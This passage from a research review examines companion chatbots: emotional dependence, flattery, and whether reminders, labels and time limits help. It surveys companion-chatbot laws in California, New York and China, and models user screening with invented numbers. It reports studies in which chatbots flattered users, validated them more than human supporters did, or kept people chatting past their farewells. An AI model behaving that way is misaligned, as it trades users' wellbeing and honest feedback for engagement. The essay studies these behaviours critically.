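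It is unknown whether users would take the advice. A lonely man might call his brother, or he might feel that even the chatbot is rejecting him. Texting another student did reduce loneliness in the two-week experiment, so the advice could help if people followed it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and people who read them were less willing to make up. A chatbot may therefore help someone's friendships more by considering the friend's point of view than by ending each reply with a suggestion to go out more.

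### What developers have changed

Developers want their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues report that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI has also warned that chatbots could be addictive.

The clearest change in the other direction came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The new model was reportedly colder and less flattering than GPT-4o, which many users had liked for its warmth, according to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026). Even if so, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the eight models that validated users and agreed with them more than human supporters did.

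Those scores measure the model's replies, not whether anyone became less dependent. OpenAI could measure dependence better than outsiders can, by using its classifiers for emotional conversations to compare heavy users before and after a model change.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hope to help developers identify problems before release. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes their plan to simulate long relationships between chatbots and model-generated users, and to learn from court documents about real cases. They have not yet reported results. Simulations could show which models start to behave possessively after 200 conversations, but not whether real users would neglect their friends.

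### The case for keeping warmth

People like warm chatbots, and some benefit from them. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness, apparently because users felt heard. The Italian participants felt a stronger sense of belonging. In Boles's article, De Freitas says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But the benefits may be brief, as they were in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

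Taking warmth away can also hurt people who are used to it. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after two major updates. The updates were Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors, and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

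These are shares of posts, not of users. People who post on such forums tend to be heavy users, and those who didn't mind an update had little reason to write about it. A word like "depressed" is also not a diagnosis. Still, the posts show that some people experience an update as losing someone, and a company that knows this should not change a companion chatbot abruptly.

However, this is a stronger argument against sudden changes than for warmth. Someone who starts with a less effusive chatbot loses nothing if it stays that way. Gradual changes and advance notice might soften the loss for existing users. OpenAI announced GPT-5 beforehand, and its users reacted less strongly than Replika's did, but the products and updates differed too much to attribute this to the notice. De Freitas also points out that attachment makes people vulnerable to whatever the company does next. On that view,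 the grief is a reason not to encourage so much attachment.

Companies can also make a chatbot warm without making it flatter users. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot, for example, still made people's political views less extreme. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on warm replies without specifically rewarding accuracy. A developer could add examples in which a kind reply corrects a sad user's mistake, though the study doesn't show how well that would work.

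### Lowering anthropomorphism without lowering dependence

Some people become hooked on chatbots for reasons that have little to do with seeing them as people. Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit posts and comments about chatbot addiction and distinguished three types. In one, people treat the chatbot as a companion. The other two are escapist roleplay, in which they become absorbed in stories, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which they can't stop asking questions. The sample can't show how common each type is, and the writers described their own problems, which no clinician had assessed.

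A woman who stays up until 4 a.m. directing a fantasy saga with a chatbot may know that the characters are just text. If the chatbot stopped claiming to have feelings, she would have no reason to go to bed earlier. It might help her more if it let her leave when she said goodnight, even if it seemed just as human as before.

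## Do reminders, labels and usage limits lower the risk?

A company can add a notice that its chatbot isn't human, prompt people to take a break, or end the session after an hour, all without changing what the chatbot writes. Lawmakers may have begun with notices because it is easier to check whether a notice appears than whether a chatbot is too warm. New York and California now require notices, and China requires measures against addiction. It is much less certain that any of these measures makes people less dependent.

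### The assumption behind reminders

Reminders make sense if people become dependent because they are mistaken about what they are talking to. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, describes the mistake as the illusion that the program contains a conscious, intelligent mind. It calls this the Eliza effect, after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to his simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

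A user may believe that a human is typing the replies, or may know that a program writes them but believe that the program has feelings. A notice such as "you are not communicating with a human" corrects only the first mistake. Someone who thinks his chatbot suffers can agree with the notice and still think so.

Many people also form bonds without making either mistake. Fabes and colleagues cite interviews in which Replika users described something much like a human friendship. They also cite a study that found trust and self-disclosure grew over time, and another that found some users treated the relationship as a game or a way to reflect on themselves. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people knew they were talking to an AI, and many still felt sad when the conversations ended.

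For some users, a chatbot's main attraction is that it isn't human. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher at Michigan State University, told The Independent that people confide in chatbots because they believe that nonhumans won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding then leads to attachment. If a boy comes out as gay to a chatbot because he is afraid of what his classmates would do with the information, a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person would confirm his reason for confiding in it.

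Some users mistakenly believe they are talking to a person, and a notice could help them. They might include a young child who thinks there is a person inside the phone, or an adult who has moved from a dating site to a conversation with a bot without realizing it. But these users are probably a small share of the people who become attached to companion chatbots.

### Labels and short lessons

The experiments mostly test persuasion. In Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly change how people judged a quarrel, but it made them less willing to come back. That is a reason to label a chatbot that users might mistake for a person. The study provides little evidence about dependence, because each participant read only one reply.

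Other studies had no unlabelled group for comparison, but they show that a label doesn't stop people from being influenced. In the population quiz, people often took advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and Hruschka and Appel's participants moderated their political views after knowingly talking to an AI.

A short lesson on how language models work is meant to correct a deeper misunderstanding than a label does. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues showed people a video about word prediction, which made them warier of contradictory answers but hardly changed how much of a mind they attributed to LLMs. In a much smaller study, Swoopes and colleagues showed people how a model's answers vary and found no significant effect on anthropomorphism or trust. Both experiments lasted minutes and used unfamiliar systems, so neither could have detected a change in dependence.

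Fabes and colleagues state that users who understand chatbots as statistical language models respond differently from those who treat them as conscious. They cite a 2008 study for this, from long before chatbots ran on LLMs. Even if the difference exists, people who think of chatbots as software may already have been less drawn to them, so teaching other users how chatbots work might not make them respond the same way.

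Lessons may still be worth giving to reduce overreliance. A student who has learned that a model can invent references has a reason to check them, whether or not she believes the model has feelings.

### Repeated reminders, breaks and time limits

Unlike labels, repeated reminders interrupt people who have been talking to a chatbot for some time. In February 2026, Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, urged researchers to study how reminders affect whether people become emotionally dependent, and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). By then, New York had required such reminders for three months.

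The evidence on break prompts and time limits is indirect. The month-long trials asked people to use a chatbot regularly, and none randomly assigned a usage limit. Heavier users had worse outcomes in Fang and colleagues' trial, but they chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavier use may not have caused those outcomes. In Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults, frequency of use correlated at 0.53 with how dependent people considered themselves. That correlation is strong, but the respondents counted frequent use as part of being dependent. A time limit would therefore reduce that sign of dependence by definition, whether or not anyone's life improved.

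Whether a usage limit helps probably depends on what people do instead of using the chatbot. For example, texting another student made first-semester students less lonely, but using a chatbot did not. A limit may help a teenager if she talks to her mother instead, but it achieves nothing if she switches to another company's chatbot.

Break prompts may have an advantage over limits because they leave the decision to the user. In the farewell experiments, people often kept chatting out of politeness or curiosity, so a prompt that makes it easy to leave might help them. But a person who has already tried and failed to stop needs more than a suggestion, and may learn to dismiss the prompt without reading it.

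A useful experiment would recruit heavy users of companion chatbots and randomly assign them to a reminder, a break prompt, a daily limit or no change. It would have to last for months and separately measure anthropomorphism, distress without the chatbot and time with other people. It should also record use of other apps.

### Could reminders do harm?

In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that mandatory reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. For example, a widower whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot would be reminded every few hours that he isn't talking to a person.

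The researchers also worry about privacy. According to WUWM, a Milwaukee public radio station, they argue that people who are reminded that a chatbot is artificial may be more inclined to tell it intimate things. The law doesn't protect these disclosures the way it protects what people tell a doctor or a lawyer.

Users who already know that a chatbot isn't human could still be upset by a reminder, because people can know something without dwelling on it. The widower knows that his wife is dead, but he would still be hurt if an app mentioned it every three hours.

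But if a reminder can hurt people by drawing attention to what they already know, it might also help them in the same way, for example by prompting the widower to call his daughter. The researchers' argument shows that a reminder may not be harmless, but an opinion paper can't settle which effect is larger.

An essay in Undark, a science magazine, proposed that chatbots frequently remind people during emotionally sensitive conversations that they are talking to an AI with clear limits, because a single disclosure isn't enough. It also proposed that when someone shows signs of psychosis or talks about self-harm, the chatbot should stop going along with delusions and direct the person to human support. On this view, reminders are part of a response to danger, which may justify briefly disappointing the person.

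The two positions overlap, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Both are therefore reasons not to show a notice on a fixed schedule. A man who has been writing about his divorce since midnight would see the same reminder at 3 a.m. as someone who has been planning a fantasy novel. The reminder won't help him if he is in danger, and if he isn't, it may only make him feel more alone.

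### What the law requires

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Age group and trigger | Duty and interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All ages, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | A clear notice that it is not human; no set interval | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are under 18 | Disclosure that it is AI, plus a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human | In force, but repealed by SB 1119, probably from January 1, 2027 |
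| California, SB 1119 | Users under 18 | Periodic notices with no fixed interval; default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day | Starts July 1, 2027 |
| New York, Section 1702 | All users of AI companions | A notice at the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| New York, S9051B | Users under 18 | A ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature | Starts January 1, 2027 |
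| China, interim measures | Users of services that offer continuing emotional interaction | Anti-addiction measures, with extra protection for minors and elderly people | In force since July 15, 2026 |

An early version of SB 243, summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reminders for every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, so an app that clearly presents itself as an AI companion may not have to give them one. Most of these duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

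California has since replaced its rules for minors with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The law deletes the three-hour reminder but sets no date for the deletion, and its new protections start on July 1, 2027. Most California laws take effect on the following January 1. If the deletion does too, the state's minors will have neither the old reminder nor the new protections for six months, unless another law fills the gap.

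Under SB 1119, only a parent can change the time limits. The default settings also turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots but not those of its competitors, so a teenager could spend two hours on each of several apps. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

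New York's notice requirement is simpler. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the company to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would be misled. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) lists the law's effective date.

New York's newer law restricts what chatbots may do with minors. It bars chatbots from pretending to be human and from encouraging self-harm, among other things (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can sue developers, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

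China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. China issued them on April 10, 2026 (City-Yuwa's full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), and they took effect in July (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The services' other duties include safety assessments (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Services must not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behavior (Hunan Provincial Government, *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors*, 2026).

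The draft rules China published in December 2025 included an alert after two consecutive hours of use, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final measures may set a different interval or none, so the two-hour figure is not a reliable guide to current law.

### How well the duties fit the evidence

California's notice for adults fits the evidence best in one respect, because it applies only when someone might mistake the chatbot for a person. New York's notice also goes to people who have known for months that their companion is a program. Laestadius said the evidence doesn't support the idea that such users would be less attached if they "just remembered" what they were talking to.

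The three-hour interval can also miss habitual users. A 15-year-old in California who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night may never see the reminder, while one who spends one whole Sunday on a role-playing story will see it more than once. Once the two-hour daily limit applies, a three-hour reminder would serve no purpose for most minors in the state.

The time limits are based on correlations between heavy use and worse outcomes, so they are a guess, though a cautious one for children, and parents can adjust them. SB 1119's bans on excessively flattering children and on discouraging them from taking breaks have better support, because experiments have tested similar behaviors on adults.

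Lawmakers have also considered at least one rule that the evidence counts against. As introduced, the New York State Senate's bill on minors, *S. 9051* (2026), classified it as unsafe for a chatbot to refer to itself with "I", "my" or "me". In Cohn's experiment with adults, replacing "I" with "the system" did not make the system seem less humanlike.

California's law could eventually produce better evidence. By 2028, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, though these tests won't show whether the features reduce harm. Audits, due from 2029 for large companies, must document tests of how well the companies' protections work. But companies' reports to the attorney general are confidential, and the public will get only a high-level summary.

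Researchers could roughly test the effect of reminders without waiting for the audits, by comparing how usage and distress changed in New York and California. Reminders have been mandatory for adults in New York since November 2025, but not for most adults in California. The test assumes that companies show the reminders only where the law requires them.

### Whom should the protections cover?

Whom the laws cover depends mostly on age. Young adults don't seem to be especially prone to anthropomorphism, and studies of children are too small to show much. A government can still have good reasons to protect children even if age predicts dependence poorly. Children have less experience, and parents already limit many things that most children could use safely.

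China also singles out elderly people, though surveys disagree about whether older people see chatbots as more humanlike than younger people do. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and propose also considering mental condition. This sounds sensible, because a lonely or anxious adult may need more protection than a cheerful 17-year-old, but such adults are hard to identify.

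Suppose an app has 10,000 users, of whom 200 (2%) will become emotionally dependent, and the company gives extra protection to the 2,000 who score highest on a questionnaire. These numbers are invented. In the survey of Chinese companion users, dependence had a correlation of 0.19 with loneliness and 0.56 with anthropomorphism. If the same correlations held here and scores followed a bell curve, the results would be roughly as follows.

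| | Flag the loneliest 2,000 | Flag the 2,000 who anthropomorphize most |
|---|---|---|
| Future dependent users flagged | 70 | 145 |
| Future dependent users missed | 130 | 55 |
| Other users flagged wrongly | 1,930 | 1,855 |

Choosing 2,000 people at random would find 40 of the 200 who become dependent, and the loneliness questionnaire finds only 30 more. It misses about two-thirds of the 200, and 96.5% of the people it flags would not have become dependent. Selecting people by anthropomorphism would find many more of the 200, but about 93% of those flagged still would not become dependent, because dependence is rare in this example. If 10% of users became dependent instead of 2%, about 85% of the people flagged for loneliness would be flagged wrongly.

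Even this assumes screening works better than the evidence shows, because the survey didn't test whether the scores predict who becomes dependent later. People might also answer less honestly if a high score meant losing features.

How much the wrong flags matter depends on what the company does to the people it flags. If it only makes the "end chat" button easier to find, 1,930 mistakes would do almost no harm, but then it could do the same for everyone and skip the questionnaire. If it cuts people off after an hour or deletes the chatbot's memory of them, the mistakes matter a good deal. The company would also have to collect and store information about its users' loneliness or mental health. Screening for loneliness could backfire if it determines who gets "not human" reminders, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect those reminders to hurt lonely people.

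Age checks also flag some people wrongly. SB 1119 lets a company skip age checks if it applies the children's protections to everyone. The company then can't lift the time limits for a user unless it actually knows the user is an adult, so a 40-year-old could be limited to two hours a day.

Companies could instead respond to what people do. Deleting and reinstalling an app four times, or writing about being unable to stop, is a more direct sign of trouble than a high loneliness score. Such signs will also miss some people and produce false alarms. Existing dependence scales can't easily fill the gap, because they matched young adults' own reports poorly in Milton and colleagues' survey. Companies wouldn't need to guess who is in trouble if they offered help to every user, such as a self-imposed daily limit that is hard to undo at midnight.
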